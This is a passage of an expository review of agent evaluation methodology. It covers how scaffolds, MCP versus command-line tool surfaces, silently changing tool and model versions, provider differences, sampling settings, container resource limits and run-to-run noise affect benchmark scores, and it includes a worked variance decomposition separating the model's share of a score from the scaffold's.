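An agent can work with GitHub through an MCP server, which supplies a definition for every operation, or through a shell and GitHub's command-line program, gh. With gh, the model relies mostly on what it learned in training. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, August 2026) compared the two using seven scaffolds and five models, though not in every combination. Each agent had to find an issue, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, commit it, open a pull request and count the files in a folder. The researchers then inspected the repository instead of relying on the agent's closing message.

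Five of the scaffolds support MCP and ran under both conditions. In one condition, the researchers attached GitHub's server, with 44 tools, and left the shell without GitHub credentials. In the other, they attached no server and the agent used gh. Each pair of runs used the same model, scaffold and task, so this part of the study isolates the tool surface well.

The MCP and command-line runs showed no consistent difference. In the 13 pairs where both runs succeeded, the MCP run used between 0.43 and 29 times as many input tokens as the command-line run, with a median ratio of 0.93. Repeating an identical configuration typically changed its token count by a factor of about 1.5, and nine of the 13 ratios fell within that range. Three of 19 runs failed under each condition.

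The tools probably did matter for some pairings of model and scaffold, though this doesn't show in the average. Qwen3.6-27B in Codex used about 83,000 tokens with the command line and 2.4 million with the server attached, a gap much larger than the widest variation between reruns. GLM-5.2 in the scaffold qwen-code failed all four attempts with the server attached but succeeded without it.

Differences between scaffolds were more consistent. With no server attached, the median successful run used 14,660 tokens in the minimal scaffold pi and 410,797 in Claude Code, although the Claude Code figure is based on two runs. Claude Code sends definitions for 27 built-in tools with every request, which explains some of the gap, but the scaffolds differ in too many other ways to say how much.

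How a scaffold delivers tool definitions may also affect how many tokens an agent uses. Four of the scaffolds sent all 44 GitHub definitions with every request. Hermes sent seven, including one for a tool that looks up the others and one for a tool that calls them by name, and its successful runs used about a third as many tokens. Alier Forment and colleagues don't attribute the difference to this method, because Hermes was the only scaffold that used it and contributed only four runs. Still, a list of available operations would be the same for all five scaffolds, so a record of the tool surface should also include the definitions the model received.

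The study also tested a bad credential by accident. A configuration error made the server start with the credential's name instead of its value, so GitHub refused every call. The model still received all the tool definitions and called the tools, and the run completed part of the work at a cost that looked normal. Only the agent's closing message mentioned the fault. After the researchers corrected the error, the same configuration succeeded all three times, and the share of MCP spending on failed runs fell from more than 40% to 12.9%.

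An agent may not use a tool it is given. In an earlier trial on a public repository, the researchers attached the MCP server in 21 runs. Six runs used only its tools, and another six did everything through the shell. Telling the agent which interface to use made little difference. Removing the shell's credentials worked better, although two of the 17 MCP runs with recorded calls still never used an MCP tool. To attribute a result to a tool, an evaluator therefore needs the log of calls as well as the list of tools.

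### Adding, removing and rewriting tools

Adding one tool appears to have changed a ranking on SWE-bench Pro. The tool, Morph's WarpGrep, searches code for a programming agent. Zhang and colleagues report that adding it to otherwise identical infrastructure raised scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points and reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They classify this as a change to the tool layer alone.

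That is accurate for the main model's list of tools, but Morph describes the new tool, WarpGrep, as a subagent, a second agent that the first one calls like a tool. It searches over several turns in its own context window, running eight searches at a time, and returns only the relevant lines. Morph's *WarpGrep v2* adds that the company trained it for this job with reinforcement learning. Adding WarpGrep therefore also adds a second model and more computation, and it keeps unsuccessful searches out of the main model's context.

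The reversal is weak evidence for Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that the case reveals an interaction, meaning that a tool suits one model better than another. If the subagent adds almost the same amount to every model, two models that both have it will keep their order unless they started about a tenth of a point apart. The reversal probably compares MiniMax with the subagent to Claude without it. A buyer might find that comparison useful, but it doesn't show an interaction. The scores also come from the seller. A notice in Wombatech's *SWE-bench Pro*, a copy of Morph's page, describes them as self-reported results of internal runs in March 2026.

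Vercel, a web-hosting company, reported that its internal agent d0 improved when most of its tools were removed. The agent turns employees' questions into database queries. Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* (December 2025) describes replacing most of the specialised tools with a command shell. The old code lists 17 tools, and the new code lists two, the shell and one that runs database queries. Both versions used Claude Opus 4.5. The success rate rose from 80% to 100%, and the average time per question fell from 275 to 77 seconds.

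This is Vercel's account of its own product, and the test had five questions, so the rise in success amounts to one more correct answer. Vercel also dropped heavy prompting, hand-written retrieval and careful context management, and gave the model direct access to the files that describe its data. Zhang and colleagues again list only a tool change, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the number of tools from that of the other changes. Vercel says the simpler agent worked only because those files were already clear and well organised.

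Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, come closer to separating the effects of the parts. They used one agent to improve the scaffold of a second agent, which started with a command shell as its only tool. The second agent ran GPT-5.4 on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. After each round, the first agent studied the failures and edited the second's system prompt, tools, long-term memory or middleware (code that intervenes between model calls). The researchers later put each revised component into the original scaffold by itself.

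| Scaffold | All 89 tasks | 55 medium tasks | 30 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.7% | 78.2% | 51.7% |
| Original with revised memory | 75.3% | 83.6% | 63.3% |
| Original with revised tools | 73.0% | 87.3% | 46.7% |
| Original with revised middleware | 71.9% | 81.8% | 50.0% |
| Original with revised system prompt | 67.4% | 78.2% | 46.7% |
| All revisions | 77.0% | 88.2% | 53.3% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from tools, middleware and memory rather than the system prompt. The design supports that kind of conclusion because each of the middle rows changes one component, but the differences are small. The revised tools gained 3.3 points, about three tasks out of 89, which could easily be chance. Memory gained more than tools did. The three separate gains add up to 11.1 points, while the full version gained 7.3, so their effects partly overlap. The new prompt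 may still help in the full version, because its rules depend on the other revised parts. Removing only the prompt from the full version would test that.

The tool revision also shows that a tool's name can convey little about what the tool does. The agent had a shell before and after the revision, but the new shell has 1,364 lines of code and automatically shows the model hints from files near each command it runs. It also includes a guard on publishing work, which ended some hard tasks too early. Some of this code builds context, which other scaffolds do outside their tools.

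The overall gain of 7.3 points probably overstates the improvement too, because Lin and colleagues chose the best of ten rounds using the same 89 tasks on which they report the result. On SWE-bench Verified, which they didn't use for selection, the revised scaffold solved 75.6% of tasks and the original 75.2%, although the revised one used 12% fewer tokens. The method also includes an agent that looks for useful material in outside sources. According to *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), this agent brings in scaffolds that other people have already tuned to the benchmark. If so, some of the improvement came from their work. Lin and colleagues describe a more limited search, a single pass through public references for a few reusable skills.

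### Declaring tools as a separate factor

*HEPTABench*, the particle-physics framework, lets experimenters vary tools independently. A *loadout* is a declared selection of the capabilities available to the agent. The core loadout consists of the scaffold's general tools, such as file access and code execution. A domain-specific loadout adds a versioned set of scientific tools and any accompanying instructions. Experimenters can reuse a domain-specific loadout with another model or scaffold without rewriting the tasks.

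The framework separates six factors: the task, the model, the harness, the provider that serves the model, the tools and skills, and the scaffolding. "Scaffolding" has an unusual meaning here, the prompts, formulas and files supplied with a task. If a loadout includes new instructions, the experimenter must also record a change in scaffolding, because otherwise a benefit from better advice would look like a benefit from better tools. The run record also includes the definitions the model received and the versions of the toolkits and outside programs, where these are available.

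In one experiment, agents worked out symbolic formulas for particle decays in eight tasks, with ten trials of each. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 8% of trials with the core tools and 79% with symbolic physics tools added. GPT-5.5 succeeded in every trial with the core tools alone. In a longer calculation of how sensitive a detector would be to a new particle, four coding-agent systems all became more accurate and consistent when they had the domain tools.

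Haiku's gain from 8% to 79% is too large to be chance, and the design lets us attribute it to the loadout as a whole. But a tested physics routine does part of the calculation for the model, much as ComtradeBench's original scaffold did with trade records. The 79% measures how well Haiku can use a working tool, while the 8% measures how well it can build its own method. A laboratory deciding what to deploy may care only about how well the model uses the tool. The two models also differ by 92 points with the core loadout, so giving the tools to only one of them would badly distort the comparison.

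Two scaffolds with the same declared domain-specific loadout may still offer different ways to edit files or search the web, because core tools differ from one scaffold to another. For the detector calculation, the experimenters switched off Claude Code's two web tools so that the agent couldn't use them to look up existing solutions.

### Tools that change under a fixed name

Fixing the tool versions in a loadout helps only if the same code runs each time, and a tool's operator can replace that code without changing the tool's name. Kim and Kang found an example in GitHub's MCP server. When a create_repository call gives only a name, version 1.4.0 requests a private repository, while version 1.3.0 requests a public one. The model can form a correct call from the newer definition and get the opposite result if an older copy of the server handles it.

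This can happen during ordinary maintenance. Operators often replace a service's copies one by one, so old and new versions run side by side for a while. Kim and Kang ran two old and two new copies of the GitHub server and distributed requests among them. Whenever a call based on the new definition reached an old copy, it requested a public repository. Keeping each session on one version prevented the error, as did stating the privacy setting explicitly. A benchmark run during such an update could involve two different tools under one name.

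Comparing tool definitions would reveal the GitHub change but not every change like it. The database tool DBHub has the same relevant definition in versions 0.22.2 and 0.22.6, but in read-only mode the older version let a call alter the database and the newer one rejected the same call. A hash of the definition would be the same for both versions, even though an agent tested with one and deployed with the other would have different abilities to change the database.

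Tools that run on the user's own machine can change too. An agent's configuration file often names a package to download, and if it doesn't specify a version, a later installation may fetch different code. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) scanned 3,171 public GitHub repositories for this and related problems in September 2026. Of these, 2,660 were assembled agent setups and the rest were collections of skills, which are reusable instructions for particular tasks. An MCP package without a fixed version appeared in 260 setups (9.8%), or 24.5% of the 1,063 setups that configure MCP.

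The scan also covers permissions. In 67 setups, the settings approve broad classes of commands in advance, such as running any Python program. In 101 setups, skills approve tools just as broadly. These grants let an agent do more without asking, and they increase the possible damage if a package or instruction later turns out to be harmful.

These figures describe what configuration files declare. Kapner and colleagues did not observe the agents running, and a copy of the package already stored on the machine may delay any change. Their search also favoured repositories that advertise agent tools, so the percentages may not hold for private company setups. Permissions are hard to read from a file. The scanner wrongly counted a broad approval for the file-search command find as permission to run other programs, because find can start them. Claude Code makes an exception and still asks the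 user, so the researchers removed 62 findings. Another scaffold might treat the same line differently, so two agents with identical permission files could have different permissions.

### A signed record for each tool version

Specifying an exact package version prevents the simplest of these changes. The package may still download other packages, whose versions also need to be pinned, usually in a lockfile that lists them all. Users can pin the version of a remote service only if the operator keeps old versions available and lets users select them.

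One proposal, ETDI, stores the version and hash of each tool definition a user has approved, and asks for approval again when the definition changes. Kim and Kang note that this protects the definition but not its link to the code behind it. They propose a gateway between the scaffold and the tool servers that issues a signed credential for each tool. The credential ties the definition to a registered implementation, and the registration covers the program, its configuration, feature switches and dependencies. The scaffold stores the credential outside the model's context. When a call is ready to run, the gateway sends it to the registered implementation. If the operator has retired that implementation, the gateway sends the call to the one successor that was approved when the model formed the call.

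Kim and Kang tested this on six GitHub calls that were waiting when the server version changed. Three would still have created private repositories, but the other three would have created public ones. Their system completed the first three and blocked the others. Requiring the exact original version blocked all six, and approving the new version for every call let all six through. Six calls are enough to demonstrate the mechanism but not to estimate how often it would fail. The system also relies on people to register implementations correctly and review how each tool behaves.

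An evaluator could use a simpler form of the same idea, a signed manifest for each tool version that lists the tool's definition, a digest of its code, its configuration and the permissions it needs. The signature would show who issued the manifest and that nobody had altered it since, but not that the tool is safe or that a remote operator is running the listed code. If the operator publishes no manifest, the evaluator can still save the definitions the model received, the version the server reported, the date and the responses to each call. These records can't restore an old version, but they may reveal that a tool changed between two tests.

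## Model versions, run settings and computing resources

A provider can replace the model behind a name, just as a tool's operator can replace the tool's code. Even after fixing the scaffold and every tool version, an evaluator still needs to know which model was used, its settings and what machine the agent worked on.

### Aliases and snapshots

Evaluators usually reach a commercial model through an API, an interface that accepts requests containing a model name. Some names are aliases, which the provider switches to newer versions over time. Two evaluators who use the same alias in March and September may test different models. Other names include a date and refer to a snapshot, a single version that the provider is supposed to leave unchanged. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026), a study of how text in the context influences models' decisions, lists dated snapshots such as gpt-5.6-sol-20260709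 and the company whose API served each one. For models that the researchers ran themselves, it also gives the software versions, the number format and the types of processor.

API users can't directly check that a model snapshot has stayed the same. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for changes in the APIs' outputs. Before a model produces a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints, each serving one model from one provider, and requested a single token with these values. Because the values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, the researchers compared the average over 24 requests with the average over the next 24. They counted a change only if the difference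 was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average.

They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 a year per endpoint. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable because anyone can download their trained weights. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change, but a GPT-4o endpoint on Microsoft's Azure service did, so a model's developer and another company serving the same model may handle updates differently.

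No provider confirmed any of these changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method also can't distinguish new weights from new serving software, and one of the 37 cases looks like a superficial change in how the provider converts tokens to text. It works only where the API returns log probabilities, as 23% of the reachable endpoints did on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) doesn't need log probabilities. It uses prompts for which even a tiny change in the model greatly alters the output, and demonstrates this approach on 131 endpoints.

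Some changes are easier to document because they cause errors. Chauvin and colleagues recorded that between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 24 September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests sent through OpenRouter to its GPT-4.1 models for fewer than 16 output tokens. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed the "stop" option from the API for o3 and o4-mini, which broke several scaffolds. The model names stayed the same in both cases. After the second change, an evaluator who looked only at the scores could have concluded that the model was weaker when the API was actually rejecting requests.

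### The same weights from different providers

An evaluator can download open weights as a fixed file, but most people rent access from hosting companies, which decide for themselves how to run it. They may quantise the weights (store them with fewer bits to save memory) or use different inference engines, the programs that carry out the model's calculations.

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, measured the resulting differences for six open models. They reached all the providers through one aggregator, fixed the provider for each request and turned off automatic fallbacks. The table gives some of their results.

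| Model | Task | Providers | Range of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Classification | 9 | 100% at all |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Extraction | 10 | 93–100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Multi-step maths | 11 | 40–75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Classification | 5 | 100% at all |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Multi-step maths | 5 | 56–85% |
| DeepSeek-chat-v3.1 | Multi-step maths | 7 | 100% at all |

These were light probes, and He and colleagues discuss how small samples, rate limits and token budgets can distort their results. In larger tests of 100 to 150 questions per endpoint, many providers of the same model scored about the same. One deployment of Llama-3.3-70B came close to the others on knowledge questions but did far worse on multi-step reasoning. An evaluator who asked it only a few easy questions would have missed this fault, which matters for agents because their tasks depend heavily on multi-step work.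 Price barely correlated with accuracy (median rank correlation +0.05), and two endpoints that advertised the same quantisation could differ sharply.

Epoch AI ran a similar test on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and found differences between providers for every open model it tried. Much of the variation arose because some providers refused requests due to rate limits, returned empty or cut-off answers, or enforced a lower output limit than they advertised. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then counted them as wrong answers, so an unreliable provider could make a model look less capable. It doesn't apply that rule to its ordinary benchmark results. Newer models fared worse than established ones, probably because providers had not yet fixed their early bugs.

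Changing only the inference engine can change results. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports that accuracy often differed by more than several percentage points between engines, especially for reasoning models. Model rankings stayed the same in 19 of 20 engine-benchmark combinations, but the paper attributes this to large gaps between the models it tested. Engines also often disagreed on more individual answers than their total accuracies suggest, because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

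*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that providers of the same model can also offer different context windows. This affects agents because, as Lewis's experiments showed, the way a scaffold handles old material can matter much more when the window is small. Content filters can differ too. Zhu and colleagues note that Azure may block a prompt that OpenAI's own API accepts, and a benchmark that doesn't separate blocked prompts from failed tasks will record the block as a failure.

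Even the request format can affect an agent's score. The model developer MiniMax reported that its model scored 23 points higher on τ-bench through MiniMax's own API than through the widely copied OpenAI chat format, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI reports a far smaller gain, of up to 3%, on SWE-bench Verified from its newer API format.

### Which model answered

An aggregator may redirect a request to another provider if the first is unavailable, so He and colleagues turned fallbacks off. A provider could also answer with a different model than the one requested. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that providers might use lighter models at busy times or choose a variant according to the query, but they report no confirmed case.

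Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, tested whether agents remember and act on an identity installed in their stored state. Their unusually careful records include a manifest with the requested model identifiers (such as gpt-5.6-luna), the reasoning setting, and digests of the source code for the agent and the test runner. However, they had no verified link between these identifiers and publicly available endpoints, so they couldn't verify what served their requests. They also left the temperature, top-p and random seed unset and did not retain the provider's defaults. Other researchers can rescore the 1,536 saved responses but can't be sure of generating new ones under the same conditions.

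The same study shows how hard it is to recognise a fallback. In one grading run, all 768 requests specified Claude Opus 5, but some usage records also contained an identifier for Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model. Claude Code totals usage for a whole command instead of assigning it to individual outputs, so Zhao and Zhao do not conclude that Haiku graded any answers. A scaffold that used a small model for a side task would produce the same records. Saving any model identifier that the API returns with each response would help, although it is still only the provider's own report of which model ran.

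### Reasoning effort

Many models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or call a tool, and a reasoning-effort setting controls how much. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. They describe this in their abstract as lower accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include ties.

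The result is good evidence that extra effort did not reliably help. It does not show that extra effort lowered scores, because if the setting made no difference, about half the comparisons would show a lower score by chance. The models tested (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini) date from 2025, so newer models may respond differently.

"High" did not mean the same thing throughout that experiment either. For Anthropic's models it meant a budget of 4,096 reasoning tokens, the default in the software Kapoor and colleagues used to call them, while OpenAI does not publish its budgets. The setting may also fail to reach the model. Epoch AI found that Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct effort level for GPT-OSS from OpenRouter, so the model performed the same at all three levels. A configuration file listing the requested level as "high" would not have shown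 the level the model actually used.

### Sampling and limits

Sampling settings control how the model's probabilities become an actual choice of token. The most common one is temperature, T. If the model gives token i a raw score zᵢ, the chance of choosing it is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Suppose the date-repair agent has only two tokens to choose from, one that starts a test run, with a score of 2, and one that starts a file read, with a score of 1. It runs the tests 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, it nearly always runs the tests. The top-k and top-p settings exclude unlikely tokens before the model samples one.

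If evaluators don't set the temperature, their software uses its default. Epoch AI found defaults of 0, 0.5 and 1.0 in three well-known evaluation libraries. When it varied the prompt and temperature for GPT-OSS on GPQA-Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as much. These results don't rule out an effect on agents, which make many choices during one task.

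A step limit ends a run after a set number of model calls or turns, so it penalises agents that work in many small steps. MiniMax M2.5 repeatedly reached Vats and Golev's turn limit when run in Goose. A higher limit would have given it more chances to finish, but we can't tell from their counts how many of those runs would have succeeded.

Token limits apply either to one response or to the whole run, and reasoning counts toward them. GPT-OSS 120B needs more than 32,000 output tokens for a proper test on GPQA-Diamond, according to Epoch AI, and several providers allow fewer. With those providers, raising the reasoning effort could lower the score because more answers would be cut off. Some of the losses Kapoor and colleagues observed may have a similar cause, since an agent that spends more tokens and time on each step may complete fewer steps.

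When a run has a time limit, the provider's speed can affect the result. He and colleagues found that providers' generation speeds for the same model differed by a factor of up to 18. Suppose a repair takes 30,000 generated tokens and the agent has 480 seconds, the limit Lewis used. At 100 tokens a second, generation takes 300 seconds and leaves 180 for running tests. At 20 tokens a second, it takes 1,500 seconds, so the run fails even if every decision would have been correct.

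### Memory, processors and the operating system

An agent that writes code needs a computer to run it on. During a test, this computer is part of the evaluation setup, but its limits affect which of the agent's plans can work.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment that began when the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount but stopped the agent's container, its isolated working environment, as soon as it used more. The leaderboard's system let containers exceed the amount briefly. Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource limits, from strict enforcement to no cap, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks.

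Without a cap on resources, the success rate was 6 points higher than under strict enforcement (p < 0.01). As the limit rose to three times the recommended resources, infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate did not change detectably (p = 0.40), because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, infrastructure failures fell by another 1.6 points and the success rate rose by almost 4 points. The agent could now install large packages or run memory-intensive test suites.

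Different models may benefit from different resource limits. In one statistics task, some models start by installing a standard set of Python packages, which uses up the memory under a tight limit before they have written any code. Others write the calculation themselves and stay within the limit. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction across its own models but did not rigorously test other companies' models. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, raising memory to five times the baseline increased scores by only 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten attempts each.

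Anthropic recommends specifying both a guaranteed amount of computing resources and a higher limit at which the system stops the container, then checking that scores at the two levels agree within noise. It also suggests treating leaderboard gaps below 3 points with scepticism unless the set-ups are documented and matched. That threshold comes from Anthropic's own tests, mainly on one benchmark, so other benchmarks may need a different one.

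The operating system can influence the agent's choices as well as its resources. In Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026), Waldek Mastykarz describes giving four models the same prompts on Linux and Windows. Several chose Microsoft's .NET framework on Windows and Python or Node.js on Linux for the same task. Agents also default to a different command shell on each system, and Mastykarz argues that models are better at using Unix shells because their training data included more examples of them. A specific prompt can override these tendencies, but if the task says only to build a web service, the operating system may determine which language the agent uses.

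File paths can have a similar influence because they appear in error messages and tool output. Microsoft wanted to know whether agents would choose its Azure cloud service without a hint, but the test ran under a user account named "azureuser". The agent picked Azure, and the testers could not tell whether the path had caused it. They also saw agents leave out authentication and simplify error handling in folders with names such as "poc", short for proof of concept. Microsoft gives no scores or sample sizes, so these observations show what to control but not how much each factor matters. Testers can easily avoid such hints by using a neutral path like /workspace/project.

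A programmer's editor can also give an agent help that a test machine does not. Many editors run a language server, a program that reports errors as code is written. An agent connected to one can correct a mistake immediately, while the same agent in a bare container discovers it only when the program fails to build. Microsoft advises testers to match the environment to their users' machines and to save a manifest of it that includes the operating system, tool versions and language-server settings. The manifest should also include the scaffold version, since scaffolds often update themselves.

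### Why identical settings give different results

Two runs can differ even if an evaluator fixes everything described so far. Sampling is the intended source of variation, because at any temperature above zero the model chooses each token partly at random. Setting a seed can make the random draws repeatable, but not every provider lets users set one, and a seed does not fix the probabilities of the tokens.

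Those probabilities vary because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model adds vast numbers of such values, and the order can depend on how many other requests the server is processing in the same batch. Successive requests may also go to different types of processor. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks, the log probabilities fluctuated around their averages.

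Most of these differences are too small to matter. But if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny shift can reverse their order, so the output can change even at a temperature of zero. A short answer may differ by a word, but in an agent, as Zhu and colleagues point out, the change can lead to a different tool call, and each later step then starts from a different state. The date-repair agent might open the test file first in one run and the source file first in another, and end up with different repairs.

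*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) measured the combined effect using 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, with three models and two scaffolds. The score for a single attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was selected. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. The paper warns that reported improvements of 2 to 3 points may be noise.

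Suppose each agent's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If two equally good agents each run the benchmark once, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2), so chance alone will often produce a gap of 3 points. The 95% range for the difference is roughly 4 points either way, or just under 2 if each agent's score is averaged over five runs. These figures cover only variation between runs on the same tasks, and a new selection of tasks would add more.

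Repetition also works best when conditions vary between runs. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because API speed varies with traffic, though it has not measured the effect formally. It recommends spreading runs over several times and days. Five runs in one afternoon could all be affected by the same slow service. Repetition also cannot correct for a provider that ignores the requested reasoning effort.

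## Separating the model's share of a score from the scaffold's

Repeated runs reduce noise, but they can't divide the credit for a score between the model and the scaffold. That takes scores from several models in several scaffolds. The smallest useful case has two of each:

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Model B | 60 | 58 | 59 |
| Scaffold's average | 65 | 54 | 59.5 |

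Model A wins by 10 points in X and loses by 8 in Y, so the ranking reverses with the scaffold. The variance of the four scores, which is their average squared distance from the overall average, splits exactly into three parts:

- *Model.* The models' averages, 60 and 59, each lie 0.5 points from 59.5, which gives 0.5² = 0.25.
- *Scaffold.* The scaffolds' averages, 65 and 54, each lie 5.5 points away, which gives 5.5² = 30.25.
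- *Interaction.* If models and scaffolds contributed independently, A in X would score 59.5 + 0.5 + 5.5 = 65.5. It scores 70, which is 4.5 points more. Every other score also misses its expected value by 4.5 points, up or down, which gives 4.5² = 20.25.

The parts add up to 50.75. The model accounts for 0.5% of this, the scaffold for about 60% and the interaction for about 40%.

The model's share is tiny because model A's advantage in scaffold X and its disadvantage in scaffold Y nearly cancel. The choice of model still matters, since a company committed to scaffold X gains 10 points by choosing A.

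The shares also describe only the models and scaffolds in the table. If a weak model that scores 30 in X and 10 in Y replaces B, the model part rises to 400, the scaffold part to 100, and the interaction falls to zero. Anyone who reports the scaffold's share of a score therefore has to say which models and scaffolds they compared.

### The binding constraint thesis

Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, with models of comparable strength, changing the scaffold often moves scores at least as much as changing the model. They call this the binding constraint thesis. They define HV(M) as the variance of one model's scores across scaffolds, and MV(H) as the variance of different models' scores within one scaffold. They say an experiment under those conditions would refute the thesis if the average MV exceeded the average HV.

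The paper's own experiment with three models and three scaffolds gave the opposite result. The average HV was 18.48 squared points, 7.8 times the average MV of 2.37.

Both averages contain the interaction, as the small table shows. HV is 100 for model A and 1 for model B, so its average is 50.5, of which 30.25 comes from the scaffold and 20.25 from the interaction. MV is 25 in scaffold X and 16 in Y, so its average is 20.5, of which 0.25 comes from the model and 20.25 from the interaction. Since the interaction adds the same amount to both averages, which one is larger depends only on the model and scaffold parts, known as the main effects. Zhang and colleagues' published scores split into 0.56 for the model, 16.67 for the scaffold and 1.81 for the interaction. The ratio of the scaffold's main effect to the model's is about 30, but adding the interaction to both lowers it to the published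 7.8.

This makes the proposed test stricter than the thesis. In another passage, Zhang and colleagues state the thesis as the scaffold and interaction parts together outweighing the model part. Suppose an experiment found 10 for the model, 8 for the scaffold and 20 for the interaction. The average MV would be 30 (10 + 20) and the average HV 28 (8 + 20), so the thesis would fail the test, even though the scaffold and interaction together (28) outweigh the model (10). Reporting the three parts separately avoids this problem.

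In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the interaction between model and scaffold was small but still larger than the model's own share. GPT-5.4 came first in the bare scaffold, Kimi K2.6 in the improved one and GLM-5.1 in the full one. The researchers compared each pair of models across each pair of scaffolds and found that the order reversed in six of the nine cases. Two of these reversals depend on Kimi's lead over GPT-5.4 in the improved scaffold, which was half a point, or one success in 200 attempts. Near-tied models change places easily, so a count of reversals partly measures how close the models' scores were.

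For a better test of the interaction, Zhang and colleagues recommend partial eta-squared:

η² = SS(interaction) / [SS(interaction) + SS(error)]

SS is a sum of squared deviations, and the error term comes from differences between repeated runs. The formula therefore can't be used with only one run per combination, because the interaction can't be separated from noise. For the two runs per combination that Zhang and colleagues published, the formula gives about 0.92, which would mean that the interaction far exceeds the noise. Zhang and colleagues warn that the measure runs high in small experiments. Each combination's two scores also differ by at most one task in 100, whereas Bjarnason and colleagues found enough variation on the same benchmark to expect larger differences.

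As the scaffold improved, the gaps between models first shrank and then grew. MV fell from 1.72 in the bare scaffold to 1.17 in the improved one, then rose to 4.22 in the full one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some scaffold mechanisms compensate for a model's weaknesses, while others, such as checking each step, expose differences that were hidden before. This explanation is tentative because they tested only three models.

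Liu and Han's results come close to the refutation that Zhang and colleagues describe, because changing the model altered twice as many outcomes as changing the scaffold. But Liu and Han did not select their seven models for similar strength, so a defender could argue that the thesis doesn't cover them. Zhang and colleagues concede that "comparable" has no agreed definition and that they judge it from leaderboards whose scores depend on scaffolds. There is also no agreed way to measure how much two scaffolds differ, so an experimenter can raise HV by choosing more extreme ones. Until researchers agree on both, the thesis is hard to refute, and it is more useful as a warning about comparing models of similar strength than as a general law.

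*How good is your harness?* reaches a milder conclusion about Terminal-Bench 2.0. It uses a statistical method that attributes the variation in agents' scores to their models and scaffolds. It finds that picking the best scaffold brings a gain comparable to picking the best model, and that some scaffolds suit some models better than others. Comparable gains are far from a ratio of 7.8, but the two results also measure different things. The gain from picking the best option depends on how many options there are, and a lucky score can make an option look better than it is.

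### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Three models and three scaffolds provide little support for general claims. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Kapoor and colleagues run from Princeton University, offers far more data, covering nine benchmarks in web navigation, programming, scientific research and customer service. Their published analysis reports 21,730 attempts with nine models, at a cost of about $40,000. They found that researchers had previously tested four or more of these models in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks.

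The leaderboard's software keeps the scaffold separate from the benchmark, which in principle lets an evaluator swap one part at a time. Any scaffold can take part if it provides a standard function that accepts a task and returns an answer. The software runs the attempts in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines and records every model call and its cost.

The published analysis compares two scaffolds on only three of the benchmarks. It compares a scaffold built for the kind of task being tested with a generalist one on two of them: CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce results from scientific papers, and SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 programming tasks. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini. The generalist cost less in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

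Zhang and colleagues cite the leaderboard's results on SWE-bench Verified Mini, where moving from the specialised scaffold to the generalist one lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 68% to 34%, GPT-5 from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini by nearly 48 points. A large scaffold effect does not necessarily change the comparison between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both lost 34 points, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 led by 22 points with either scaffold, and the interaction between model and scaffold is zero for these two models. Because o4-mini lost more than the other two, changing the scaffold could change its ranking.

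In Online Mind2Web, a test on live websites, Claude models did better in the Browser-Use scaffold, while OpenAI's models were more accurate in SeeAct. An evaluator who standardised on either scaffold would have unintentionally favoured one company's models.

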